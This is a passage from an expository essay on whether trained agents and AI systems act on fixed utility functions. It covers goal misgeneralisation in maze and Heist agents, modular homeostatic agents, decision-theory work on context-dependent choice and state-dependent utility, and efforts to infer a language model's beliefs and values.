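Another critic argued that the network was too weak to be much evidence about more capable agents. On this view, a slightly better training process would produce a mouse that simply finds the cheese, and a single goal would predict its behaviour better than a set of shards. Putting the cheese in two corners instead of one during training might be enough to produce such a mouse.

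The researchers replied that the network was more than large enough for its task. Langosco and colleagues had trained a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer, and it also learned to get the cheese every time. Even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 block, which covers many entire mazes, sometimes went to the corner. The researchers also argued that an agent can plan by predicting consequences and still lack a single objective that stays fixed across situations.

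These replies make it unlikely that the mouse has mixed goals because the network is too small. But the critic blamed the simplicity of the training task more than the network, and the replies don't address that. Networks trained with larger cheese blocks did find the cheese more often, so in this setting the corner's pull seems to depend heavily on how often the corner and the cheese coincided in training. This doesn't settle whether further learning generally makes agents more coherent.

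### Several targets in Heist

A follow-up project used Heist, a game from the same collection as the mazes, to study how an agent chooses among several targets. In Heist, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The network was smaller, with five convolutional layers instead of 15, but it played almost perfectly.

The researchers then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. It could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. It had learned an order of targets and kept to it even though it no longer needed a key.

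The same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels, whereas the cheese had dedicated channels. Adding one constant to all the activity in a layer was enough to change which object the agent went for. At +4.8, it went for the green key 94% of the time, and at −5.8 it went for the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around the maze.

Strongly negative activity probably marks the areas the agent still has to visit, and fades as the agent collects the objects there. If so, raising all the activity would make the game look further along to the agent than it is. When the researchers set the activity to zero in three of the four arms, the agent always went to the remaining one. It avoided the zeroed arms whichever objects they held, so this mechanism marks places rather than kinds of object.

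A weighted sum could describe the agent's choices, with weights that depend on the stage of the game. But the network seems to be tracking its place in a sequence more than balancing four goals. The constants also push the network's activity outside its normal range, so they may not switch targets the way the network ordinarily does.

### Agents built from separate needs

Researchers can also build several goals into an agent from the start. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent that must keep four internal levels, comparable to water or blood sugar, near a target of 5. The levels fall steadily, and the agent moves around a grid to find the four resources that restore them.

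The modular version has a separate network for each need. Each network's input includes the agent's surroundings and the levels of all four needs, but its reward depends only on the level of its own need. It estimates how much future reward each move will bring. The agent adds up the four estimates for each move and nearly always takes the move with the highest total. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes such sub-agents as competing when the agent selects an action, though in this design their estimates are simply added.

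The sum has no explicit weights, but the reward has the same effect. With the settings that Dulberg and colleagues used, the drive for a need is the square of its deficit d, and the reward is the reduction in that drive. A resource that reduces the deficit by g therefore earns

d² − (d − g)² = 2dg − g²

When g is small, this is close to 2d × g, so the component value g has a weight of about 2d. Food therefore counts for more when the agent is hungrier. An increase of 0.1 earns 0.79 when the level is 4 below its target, but only 0.19 when it is 1 below.

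These weights change constantly, but the immediate rewards come from one fixed function of the agent's internal levels, the sum of the squared deficits. Changing weights are therefore compatible with a fixed utility function if that function can depend on the agent's internal state. This holds less exactly over longer periods, because each network learns the value of a move as if the agent will then make the moves that network rates highest. The other three networks' estimates will often lead the agent to choose differently, so the total of the four estimates need not equal the value of any plan the agent will carry out.

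Dulberg and colleagues compared this agent with a single network of about the same size, rewarded for reducing all four deficits together. The single network did better with a long initial period of random exploration, while the modular agent did at least as well with almost none. When one need controls the modular agent's movement, the agent visits places that the modules for the other needs would not have selected, and those modules learn from the experience. Halfway through another test, the experimenters fixed one level at 20, far outside its usual range. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but under the single network they drifted and did not clearly recover.

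*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extends the comparison to various environments. Modular agents again coped better with changing conditions, and they kept their levels stable as the number of conflicting needs grew. These results give designers a reason to build agents with separate goals, but they don't show that ordinary training would divide a single network in the same way.

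## When can context be built into one fixed utility function?

Suppose the delivery robot's weight on speed falls from 0.7 to 0.4 whenever route M is on offer, so it prefers route A to B, B to M, and M to A. No ranking of the three routes fits this cycle, but a ranking does fit if we count "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is M" as different options. From best to worst, the ranking is "A when the alternative is B", B, M, and "A when the alternative is M".

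Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* that we can replace every option with a pair made up of the option and its context. Each pair then occurs in only one context, so no two choices can conflict. This lets us build context into one fixed utility function for any agent. For a softmax agent, we can define the utility of each pair as its logit.

A function built this way only lists what the agent does. If we knew that the robot prefers A to B in one context, we could infer nothing about its preferences in any other. We can therefore test the claim that an agent has a fixed utility function only if we also specify which differences make two options distinct.

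### Which differences count?

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the agent's objectives or norms. In one of Sen's examples, a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. The guest takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. Both choices follow from the guest's politeness, but no single ranking of the slices fits them, because removing a slice the guest didn't choose shouldn't change the choice.

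One ranking fits the guest's choices if we describe each slice by its size relative to the others on the plate and rank the second-largest above the largest. Unlike "A when the alternative is B", this description applies to many menus. The ranking predicts that the guest will take the second-largest of five slices, and a guest who took the third-largest would refute it. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008), a norm instead rules out some options, and the agent then chooses from the rest using a fixed ranking.

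Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that redescribing the slices saves the consistency condition only by making it inapplicable. If every slice has a new description on each plate, the smaller menu is no longer part of the larger one, so the condition doesn't apply to the guest's two choices. This is true if the description includes which slices are left for other people, but it seems wrong if slices are described by size rank, since both plates have a largest and a second-largest slice and the guest takes the second-largest each time.

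In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome's example, Maurice, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. If that is a good reason for a preference, staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of climbing are different options, and the cycle disappears, as the robot's did. Otherwise, the cycle remains and Maurice is irrational.

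Baccelli and Mongin endorse the philosopher James Dreier's objection that a good reason may exist without being the agent's own. If a guest takes the small slice by mistake, the fact that a polite guest would have taken it too doesn't make the first guest consistent. Baccelli and Mongin think it better to distinguish two outcomes only if the agent actually prefers one to the other, but concede that this can be hard to establish.

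Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects any substantial limit on how outcomes can be redescribed. Suppose an agent would pay to get x instead of y, although rationality requires it to be indifferent. Broome's principle gives x and y the same utility, so the agent appears to act against its own utility function. Schwarz thinks the agent pursues its desire perfectly well, but the desire is irrational. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour then fits the theory. On this view, the theory is meant to describe how goals, beliefs and actions are connected, and economists who want to predict what people buy need a narrower one.

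This explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular trained agent has a fixed utility function, since the answer would always be yes. A description is useful for that purpose only if it applies in many contexts, as "second-largest" does.

A plausible redescription can fail once someone works out the details. The economist Maurice Allais thought it reasonable to prefer a certain 100 million francs to a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He also thought it reasonable to prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. No utility function over amounts of money makes both choices maximise expected utility. A common defence is that winning nothing in the first gamble brings regret, which makes it a different outcome from winning nothing in the others. Baccelli and Mongin tried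 to derive the two choices from formal theories of regret and of disappointment. The regret theories that respected the principle Allais's choices appear to violate didn't produce those choices, while the disappointment theory produced them but broke the principle.

### A test for softmax agents

Once we have settled what counts as the same option, there is an exact test for softmax agents. A utility function u holds across contexts only if the logits have the form

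logit(a, x) = b(x) × u(a) + c(x), with b(x) > 0

The term c(x) has no effect on the softmax probabilities, and the factor b(x) sets how decisive the agent is. The agent almost always takes its favourite option when b(x) is large and chooses almost at random when b(x) is close to zero. A transformer's normalising factor has the same effect. A stricter test would also fix b(x), so that the odds never changed. This test lets b(x) vary because an agent can become more decisive without changing what it prefers.

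To apply the test, we compare the gaps between logits. Subtracting one option's logit from another's removes c(x), and dividing one gap by another removes b(x). The ratio between any two gaps must therefore be the same in every context, and no gap may change sign. An observer who can't see the logits can still calculate the gaps, because the gap between two options is the logarithm of the odds between them. With only two options there is no ratio to compare, so we only need to check that the same option has the higher logit in every context.

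With routes A, B and M, the robot's score for A exceeds its score for M by (4 + 6w) − 7, or 6w − 3. Its score for M exceeds its score for B by 7 − (10 − 6w), which is also 6w − 3. The ratio is always 1, and we can write all three scores as

score(a) = (6w − 3) × u(a) + 7, with u(A) = 1, u(M) = 0 and u(B) = −1

This has the required form when w is above 0.5. As w rises from 0.6 to 0.9, b rises from 0.6 to 2.4, so the robot becomes more decisive but its utility function over these routes stays fixed. At w = 0.4, b is −0.6, so the ranking reverses and the robot fails the test.

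The robot passes the test above 0.5 only because speed and safety average 7 on all three routes. Suppose there is also a route N at (6, 6), which is slower and riskier than M.

| Weight on speed | A's lead over M | M's lead over B | M's lead over N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

The order is A, M, N, B at both 0.7 and 0.9, so a robot that always took the top route would behave as if it had one ranking. A softmax robot fails the test because A's lead over M doubles between the two contexts while M's lead over N stays the same. A change in b could not produce this, because it would multiply both leads by the same factor.

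A change in weights is guaranteed to pass for every set of options only if it multiplies all the weights by the same positive factor. The robot's weights sum to one, so raising one lowers the other, and no change in them is guaranteed to pass. With only a few routes, a change can still pass because of where those routes happen to lie, so passing on a small set of options is weak evidence for a fixed utility function.

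### One ranking behind several frames

An observer may know that frames affect an agent's choices without knowing which frame applied to each one. Salant and Rubinstein suppose that such an observer lists, for each menu, every option the agent chooses in at least one frame. They then ask when a single ranking could produce these lists.

Suppose the robot's weight on speed is 0.7 when the dispatcher's message lists travel times first and 0.4 when it lists accident records first, and that the robot always takes its top route. When it is offered any two of A, B and M, its choice switches with the frame. When it is offered all three, it takes A or B but never M. No single ranking fits these choices, because some route would have to rank above M for the robot never to take M from all three, yet M beats A in one frame and B in the other. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who takes the best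 option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood, and so never takes the middle one of three. The robot's ranking flips in the same way when b turns negative.

They prove that two conditions together are enough for the pooled choices to fit one transitive ranking, possibly with gaps:

- In each frame, the agent takes the top option in some ordering.
- If the agent takes x from one menu in some frame, and x from another menu in some frame, there is also a frame in which it takes x from the two menus combined.

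The robot meets the first condition but not the second. It chooses M over A when accident records come first, and M over B when travel times come first, but it does not choose M from all three options in any frame.

For a complete ranking, one without gaps, the second condition has to be stronger. Suppose x and y are both on one menu, and the agent takes x from it in some frame. If the agent also takes y from another menu in some frame, there must be a frame in which it takes x from the two menus combined. Salant and Rubinstein also prove the converse, that any pooled choices produced by a complete ranking could have come from an agent that meets these conditions.

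Pooled choices may fit a fixed ranking and still reveal very little about the agent. Suppose a third frame sets the weight at exactly 0.5, where all three routes score 7, and the robot breaks ties in favour of M. Every route now comes top in some frame, so the pooled choices fit a complete ranking in which all the routes are equal, even though the robot has a clear favourite in each of the first two frames. Salant and Rubinstein get a similar result for a shopper who multiplies each product's utility by the number of advertisements for it. With the right advertising, the shopper will take any product from any menu, so the pooled choices carry no information.

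A pooled ranking can also mix preference with attention. In another of their examples, the agent looks at only the first few options in a fixed order of attention and takes the one it likes best. The pooled ranking puts one option above another only if the agent both notices it earlier and prefers it. Because the two orders play the same part in the ranking, an observer who ignores frames can't tell which is which, but one who records how many options the agent considered each time can recover both.

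### Explaining choices by salient properties

Dietrich and List try to explain why context changes a choice. In their framework, an agent sees each option as a bundle of properties that either hold or don't. They distinguish three kinds of property. An option property, such as a yoghurt being low-fat, doesn't depend on the context. A context property, such as music playing in the shop, is the same for every option. A relational property, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on the shelf, depends on both the option and the context.

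The modeller first lists the properties that might matter. An explanation then consists of a motivational salience function, which gives the properties the agent cares about in each context, and a fixed preference over bundles of properties. In context x, the agent sees option a as

(the properties of a in x) ∩ (the salient properties in x)

where ∩ means the properties that are in both sets. It takes an option whose bundle it likes at least as much as every other bundle on offer. Two contexts with the same context properties must have the same salient properties, so a modeller can't invent a shift in what the agent cares about without pointing to something that might have caused it.

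Context can affect this process in two ways. Under context-variance, the agent cares about different properties in different contexts. Under context-relatedness, some of the properties it cares about are facts about the context or about how an option relates to it. Dietrich and List illustrate both with guests choosing from a fruit basket. Coco usually doesn't mind which fruit he gets, but the smell of a chocolate-covered pear makes him hungry, and he then takes one of the largest. This is context-variance, because he cares about size only in some contexts. Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and takes the largest of the rest. This is context-relatedness, because she cares about the same properties every time, but whether a fruit is the last of its kind depends on what else is in the basket. Dietrich and List suggest that context-variance often reflects bounded rationality and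 that context-relatedness often reflects a more sophisticated kind, though they don't treat this as a rule.

Their main theorem states that an agent's choices have an explanation of this kind exactly when two conditions hold. First, the agent treats options with the same listed properties alike within a context. Second, its choices reveal consistent preferences between bundles across contexts. That is, if it has at some point taken bundle B when each of the bundles now available was on offer, even on different occasions, it must take B now if B is available.

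Further theorems cover the special cases:

- **Neither kind of context-dependence.** Similar conditions must hold using option properties alone. In particular, whenever two contexts offer the same bundles of option properties, the agent must choose the same bundles in both.
- **Context-relatedness without context-variance.** The conditions are the same as in the main theorem, so ruling out context-variance rules out no further behaviour.
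- **Context-variance without context-relatedness.** Suppose two contexts offer the same bundles of option properties, and each of those properties can make a difference to the agent's choices in both. The agent must then choose the same bundles in both.

The first and third of these theorems also assume a rich enough set of contexts.

The second result, the most important one here, is that any explanation that uses context-variance can be rewritten with fixed concerns by adding the context to the things the agent cares about. For example, Coco could always care about size and about whether the basket contains chocolate, with a fixed preference that is indifferent to size when there is no chocolate. The rewritten explanation may be more complicated and less psychologically plausible. If the modeller's list includes properties as specific as "is route A in this very context", the theorem's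 conditions exclude nothing, so the framework is as empty as the trick with option-context pairs.

### Attention or a reason?

A route is "fast" if its speed score is at least 8 and "safe" if its safety score is at least 8. Route A is then fast but not safe, and route B is safe but not fast. Suppose the robot takes A when the message lists travel times first and B when it lists accident records first.

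Context-variance would explain this if the measure listed first captured the robot's attention, so that only "fast" was salient in one case and only "safe" in the other. But the robot might treat the order as a statement of the dispatcher's priorities, and always care whether a route does well on the measure listed first. Route A has this relational property when travel times come first, and route B has it when accident records come first. Both explanations predict the same choices, but the robot's concerns are fixed only under the second.

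Salience is all or nothing, so this version of the robot ignores one measure completely. If speed instead has a weight of 0.7 in one context and 0.4 in the other, both speed and safety can affect the robot's choices in either context. The robot then breaks the condition for pure context-variance, at least if "fast" and "safe" are the only option properties on the list. A modeller could add stranger properties, such as "scores 8.2 when speed has a weight of 0.7", and make the properties for 0.7 salient in one context and those for 0.4 salient in the other. Dietrich and List use a similar device for agents that compare options with a changing reference point. But for graded weights, this only restates the change in weights.

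More observations could help show whether the list's order captures the robot's attention or gives it a reason for its choice. An experimenter could tell the robot that software shuffles the list at random. If the robot understands this and was using the order to follow the dispatcher's priorities, the order should stop affecting its choices, but if the order works by capturing attention, it should still affect them.

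The experimenter could also put a new measure first, such as fuel use. A robot that always cares about the first-listed measure should then favour the route that uses the least fuel. The context-variance explanation makes no prediction here, because under it the order determines what is salient, and nobody has observed the robot with this order. Dietrich and List prove that predictions for new contexts are accurate if the explanation of the observed choices also holds in those contexts and no further properties of the contexts change what is salient.

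Dietrich and List would also use evidence other than choices, such as verbal reports. They suggest that people may know which properties they cared about better than they know what made them care, since framing can work subconsciously. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that they never say what makes a property salient. If someone prefers coffee to tea, and the coffee is always in a red cup and the tea in a blue one, the colour of the cup would predict the choices just as well as the taste. In this case, serving the coffee in a blue cup would show which property matters to them.

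Differences in wording alone are harder to handle. Dietrich and List allow "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" to count as separate properties, although the same foods have both. Schwarz replies that an outcome may then no longer determine a list of properties, even when we know which properties are salient. If which of the two a yoghurt has depends on its label, the wording is part of the option, and the redescription problem arises again.

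The order of the message might also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but prefers to stay away if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because that offer reveals something about the acquaintance. Similarly, if the dispatcher lists accident records first only on dangerous days, the robot could switch to B because it now expects A to be riskier, with no change in its weights. Shuffling the list would not show whether the robot was inferring risk from the order or following the dispatcher's priorities, since either effect should disappear once the order means nothing.

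## Can an observer tell an agent's weights from its beliefs?

If the delivery robot takes the safe route whenever accident records come first in the message, it may be putting more weight on safety, or it may expect more accidents. An observer who knows each route's speed and safety scores can work out from the robot's choices how it trades speed against safety in given road conditions. The observer will find it much harder to work out how likely the robot thinks those conditions are, because a robot that thinks ice is likely but cares little about what happens on icy days can behave exactly like one that thinks ice is less likely but cares more.

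### Utility that depends on the weather

Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, mention someone who goes for a stroll in the park and prefers to carry an umbrella if it rains but not if it is sunny. No single utility for carrying an umbrella fits both preferences. Economists handle such cases with state-dependent utility, which an outcome has only relative to the state of the world in which it occurs. The agent then ranks its options by their expected utility:

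EU(a) = sum over s of p(s) × u(a, s)

Here p(s) is the probability that the agent gives to state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of option a in that state. Suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 8 in rain and 6 in sun, and leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sun. The walker should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above one in three. The walker's preference changes with the weather, but u stays the same.

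The robot is in the same position if its weight on speed is 0.7 on dry roads and 0.4 on ice. Route A is then worth 8.2 on a dry road and 6.4 on ice, while route B is worth 5.8 and 7.6. If the robot has to choose before it knows whether the road is icy, it maximises expected utility by taking A whenever the chance of ice is below two-thirds. So weights that change with the state of the world are not in themselves irrational.

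Bets are harder to interpret when the value of the prize depends on which event occurs. In the standard theory, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, an agent shows which of two events it thinks more likely by choosing which one to bet on. Karni and Schmeidler give an example based on life insurance, in which money is worth its face value to someone while alive and only its square root after death. This person can bet on an event with a probability of 1/20 in which they are alive, or on one with a probability of 1/3 in which they are dead. With a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 5 and the second 3.3, but with a prize of $25, they are worth 1.25 and 1.67. The person therefore switches bets when the prize changes, even though their beliefs about the two events stay the same.

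### Why choices don't reveal probabilities

In the insurance example, an observer can at least tell from the reversal that utility depends on the state. The observer gets no such sign if the utilities in one state are a multiple of those in another. Choices depend only on the product of a state's probability and the factor that multiplies every utility in that state, and doubling the probability while halving the factor leaves this product unchanged.

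The table gives two descriptions of the robot. In the first, it thinks ice and a dry road are equally likely and uses the same scale for both. In the second, it thinks the chance of ice is 80%, but its scale is four times as large on dry roads as on ice.

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ice, of a dry road | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Utility scale on ice, on a dry road | 1, 1 | 0.625, 2.5 |
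| Probability times scale | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Weights on speed and safety on ice | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.25, 0.375 |
| Weights on speed and safety on a dry road | 0.7, 0.3 | 1.75, 0.75 |
| Expected utility of A | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Expected utility of B | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The two descriptions also agree on every other route, and on any bet that pays one thing on ice and another on a dry road. We can do the same with any probabilities, as long as none is zero. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could therefore give the same beliefs to every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms, however differently the agents behave. We can't even tell which states an agent considers possible. A robot that never prepares for ice may think the roads never freeze, or it may not care which route it takes when they do.

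Choosing the description in which utility doesn't depend on the state, here the first one, doesn't always give a unique answer, because there can be more than one such description. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, retells an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in which bets pay out in two currencies and the exchange rate depends on the state. Suppose a dollar is worth 100 yen in state 1 and 200 yen in state 2, and an agent is indifferent between receiving a dollar in state 1 and receiving one in state 2.

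If a dollar has the same utility in both states, the agent must think the states equally likely. But the agent is also indifferent between 100 yen in state 1 and 200 yen in state 2, since each is worth a dollar in its state. If a yen has the same utility in both states and 200 yen are worth twice as much as 100, the agent must think state 1 twice as likely as state 2, which gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Both descriptions fit all the agent's choices. Utilities are constant across states in the first if we count money in dollars, and in the second if we count it in yen, and we can't tell from the choices which currency to use.

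Savage called the problem serious in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*).

### When the difference matters

Tsakas notes that the choice of description doesn't matter if we only want to predict more choices of the same kind. Often it still doesn't matter after the agent learns something. Karni and Schmeidler show that if two descriptions fit the same preferences, they still do after we update both on the same event by Bayes' rule. Suppose a sensor is three times as likely to beep on ice as on a dry road. If it beeps, the robot switches to B under either description.

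The descriptions predict different choices if someone tells the robot what probability to use. If it accepts a forecast of an 80% chance of ice, the robot in the first description switches to B, which now leads by 0.48. The robot in the second description already believed this, so it stays with A. *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (Grant and Karni, 2002) shows that an employer who relies on the wrong beliefs and utilities may design a contract that leads the worker to act against the employer's interests, even though those beliefs and utilities fit the worker's choices.

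### Weights within a state and across states

If the component values are known, an observer can still learn the ratio of the weights within each state. If the robot knows that the road is dry and is indifferent between two routes, one 3 points faster and the other 7 points safer, its weights on speed and safety are in the ratio 7 to 3. On ice, 2 points of safety are enough to make up for 3 points of speed, so the ratio is 2 to 3. Both descriptions in the table have these ratios. As Baccelli explains in *Expected Utility in 3D*, rescaling the utilities in a state doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes, or differences between outcomes, within that state.

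The robot therefore cares more about safety relative to speed when there is ice. However, it is unclear whether the robot cares more about safety in absolute terms. Its weight on safety rises from 0.3 on a dry road to 0.6 on ice in the first description, but falls from 0.75 to 0.375 in the second.

Softmax choice could provide the missing information, because it shows the size of the gaps between options as well as their order. In the first description, A leads by 2.4 when the robot knows the road is dry and trails by 1.2 when it knows there is ice. When the robot is unsure, A leads by 0.6, which is halfway between the two and so implies a 50% chance of ice. In the second description, A leads by 6 on a dry road and trails by 0.75 on ice, so the same lead of 0.6 implies an 80% chance of ice.

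This works only if the softmax is equally decisive in all three situations. If the robot is also more decisive when it knows the state of the road, the observer can't distinguish that from a larger utility scale. There is little reason to expect a transformer to be equally decisive across situations, because its normalising factor changes with the input.

### Reading values off an AI system

Economists made this argument about people, but it should apply equally to AI systems. Suppose a language model refuses to explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. It may put a lot of weight on preventing harm, or it may think that this user is likely to misuse the answer. We couldn't tell which from more refusals of the same kind. If the prompt made the user's purpose clear and the model believed it, we could learn how the model weighs helpfulness against harm for that purpose. We still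 wouldn't know how likely the model thought misuse was when the purpose was unclear.

Knowing the system's utility function would not solve the whole problem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an observer knows what an AI system is maximising, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. They then ask what the AI would do if a second drug fixed the patients' blood pressure.

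Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that the AI might have learned. Both imply the same results for each treatment in the original patients. Under one model, 80% of patients on the second drug have good outcomes with the first treatment and 20% with the second treatment. Under the other model, the figures are 40% and 80%. The AI's past behaviour fits both models, so an observer can't use it to predict which treatment the AI would choose for these patients. Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out at least one action in a new environment. This tends to be easier if the new conditions were already common in training.

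### Ways to recover the beliefs

Most proposed solutions add a new kind of choice, such as what the agent would choose if it were given the probabilities. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with its preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. For example, we could ask the robot to assume a 50% chance of ice and choose between a small improvement to its icy route and the same improvement to its dry one. Such choices would reveal the relative scales of the two states, and we could then work out the robot's actual beliefs from its ordinary choices.

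According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 method depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and doesn't guarantee a unique answer, whereas the approach in Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980) does. That approach also requires the agent to compare outcomes across states. For example, a football fan has to say whether watching a match in the stadium in the rain is better than watching it at home while the sun shines. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine anyone facing this choice, but they think people can make the comparison.

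An observer can easily ask a language model hypothetical questions that state the probabilities. But the answers help tell the weights on its values from its beliefs only if the model accepts those probabilities and being asked doesn't change the weights.

A second approach uses actions that change the probabilities. Suppose the robot can salt the road, which in the first description lowers the chance of ice from 0.5 to 0.2. Its choices then reveal products of 0.2 for ice and 0.8 for a dry road, instead of 0.5 and 0.5. With the scales in the second description, the new products would require probabilities of 0.32 and 0.32. These don't add up to one, so the second description is wrong.

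The argument assumes that salting doesn't change how much the robot cares about what happens in each state. The observer must also see the robot compare gains on salted and unsalted roads, so that both sets of products are in the same units. With more states, the agent must be able to shift the probabilities in more independent ways.

In *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, Drèze (2018) combines such actions with new information. In his example, a sailor crossing from Bermuda to the Azores may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage or a storm that breaks the mast. Taking on a crew makes a broken mast less likely if there is a storm, but doesn't affect whether there is one. Tomorrow's forecast changes the probability of a storm. The crew and the forecast together are enough to identify the sailor's beliefs about all three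 states, though neither is enough alone, provided the probabilities of the possible forecasts are known. Drèze concedes that the conditions for full identification fail in many situations, perhaps most. In *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, Drèze and Rustichini (2000) suggest returning to hypothetical preferences if the agent's influence is too limited.

Tsakas's method uses a proxy, a second uncertain fact that is related to the one in question but that the agent has no separate reason to care about. The method avoids both hypothetical choices and actions by the agent. In Tsakas's example, a man is paralysed and his wife is unsure whether he will recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money were worth the same to her either way, her indifference would mean she thought he had a 90% chance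 of recovery.

Now suppose the man has a 50% chance of getting an experimental drug rather than a placebo. His wife bets as if there is an 80% chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. These numbers average to 50% only if she thinks he has a 25% chance of recovering. So she must think there is a 5% chance that he both gets the placebo and recovers. Since half of all patients get the placebo, her probability of recovery without the drug is 10%, not 90%. For both sets of bets to come from the same person, an extra dollar would have to be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, so the example is more illustrative than realistic.

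The method depends on several assumptions that ordinary choices can't test. Once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she must not care which treatment he had. She must also believe that the placebo has no effect and accept that the chance of getting the drug is 50%. Tsakas argues that these assumptions are easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers.

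Sometimes an observer only needs to know whether a reported belief is too high or too low. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, first asks a voter how likely a candidate is to win, with a prize for accuracy, and then offers a choice between two coin tosses. The first toss yields either both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, or neither. The second yields either the prize or the donation, but not both. Choosing the first toss shows that the voter reported a probability higher than their real one, and choosing the second shows that they reported a lower one.

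### How serious is the problem?

Baccelli (2019) rejects two claims that the paper attributes to most of the literature: that the problem affects every theory of belief equally, and that choices can reveal beliefs only if the agent can influence the state. Some agents don't maximise expected utility with a single set of probabilities, and their choices can reveal more about their beliefs.

Suppose a cautious robot thinks the chance of ice is between 20% and 80%, and judges each route by the worst case in that range. It uses 80% for route A, which is worse on ice, and 20% for route B, which is worse on a dry road. An observer who wanted to replace these probabilities with others would have to use the same pair of scales for both routes, but then, as with the salted road, the new probabilities would not add up to one in both cases. The robot's choices can therefore reveal its range of probabilities,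 even though the robot has no influence over the ice.

Baccelli's result assumes that a state's scale doesn't vary with the option, and choices can't confirm this assumption. The range may also combine the robot's beliefs with its caution. For agents that do maximise expected utility, Baccelli finds the original problem as unsolvable as before, and concludes that it is more complex than people had thought but no less serious.

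These limits apply to evidence from choices. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions can fit the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. If the agent is a neural network, researchers can look inside it for the difference.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried this with gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI. The model had to move around a small grid shown as text, collect a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity to read its beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They inferred the value it placed on each state from its moves, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given its beliefs.

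This loss fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, although the probes became worse at locating the agent. The model's moves therefore seemed to fit its beliefs and values better, even though its beliefs hadn't become more precise. But the estimated values predicted only 29% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also estimated the values as if the model always knew its true state, so the estimates may partly reflect its mistaken beliefs. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use.

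Some failures may come from neither beliefs nor values. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall, although it answered correctly when asked separately whether that direction was blocked.

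## Does a softmax policy keep its odds when options are added?

When the delivery robot's weight on speed is 0.5, it is equally likely to take route A or route B. If the dispatcher adds a third route, softmax keeps A and B equally likely as long as their logits stay the same. But a network that takes the list of routes as input may compute new logits for A and B when the list changes, and recent tests show that AI systems often do.

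### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a general condition on choice probabilities in 1959. Write P(a, S) for the probability that an agent takes option a from menu S. If R is a smaller menu within S that includes a, Luce's choice axiom requires that

P(a, S) = P(a, R) × P(R, S)

where P(R, S) is the probability that the agent's choice from S is one of the options in R. For example, the probability of taking A from three routes must equal the probability of taking either A or B, multiplied by the probability of taking A when only A and B are on offer.

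If b is also in R, we can write the same equation for b and divide one by the other. P(R, S) cancels, so the odds between a and b are the same in both menus, which is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Softmax has this property whenever the logits are fixed. With Z for the sum of the exponentials over the whole menu,

P(a, S) / P(b, S) = [exp(logit of a) / Z] / [exp(logit of b) / Z]

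= exp(logit of a − logit of b)

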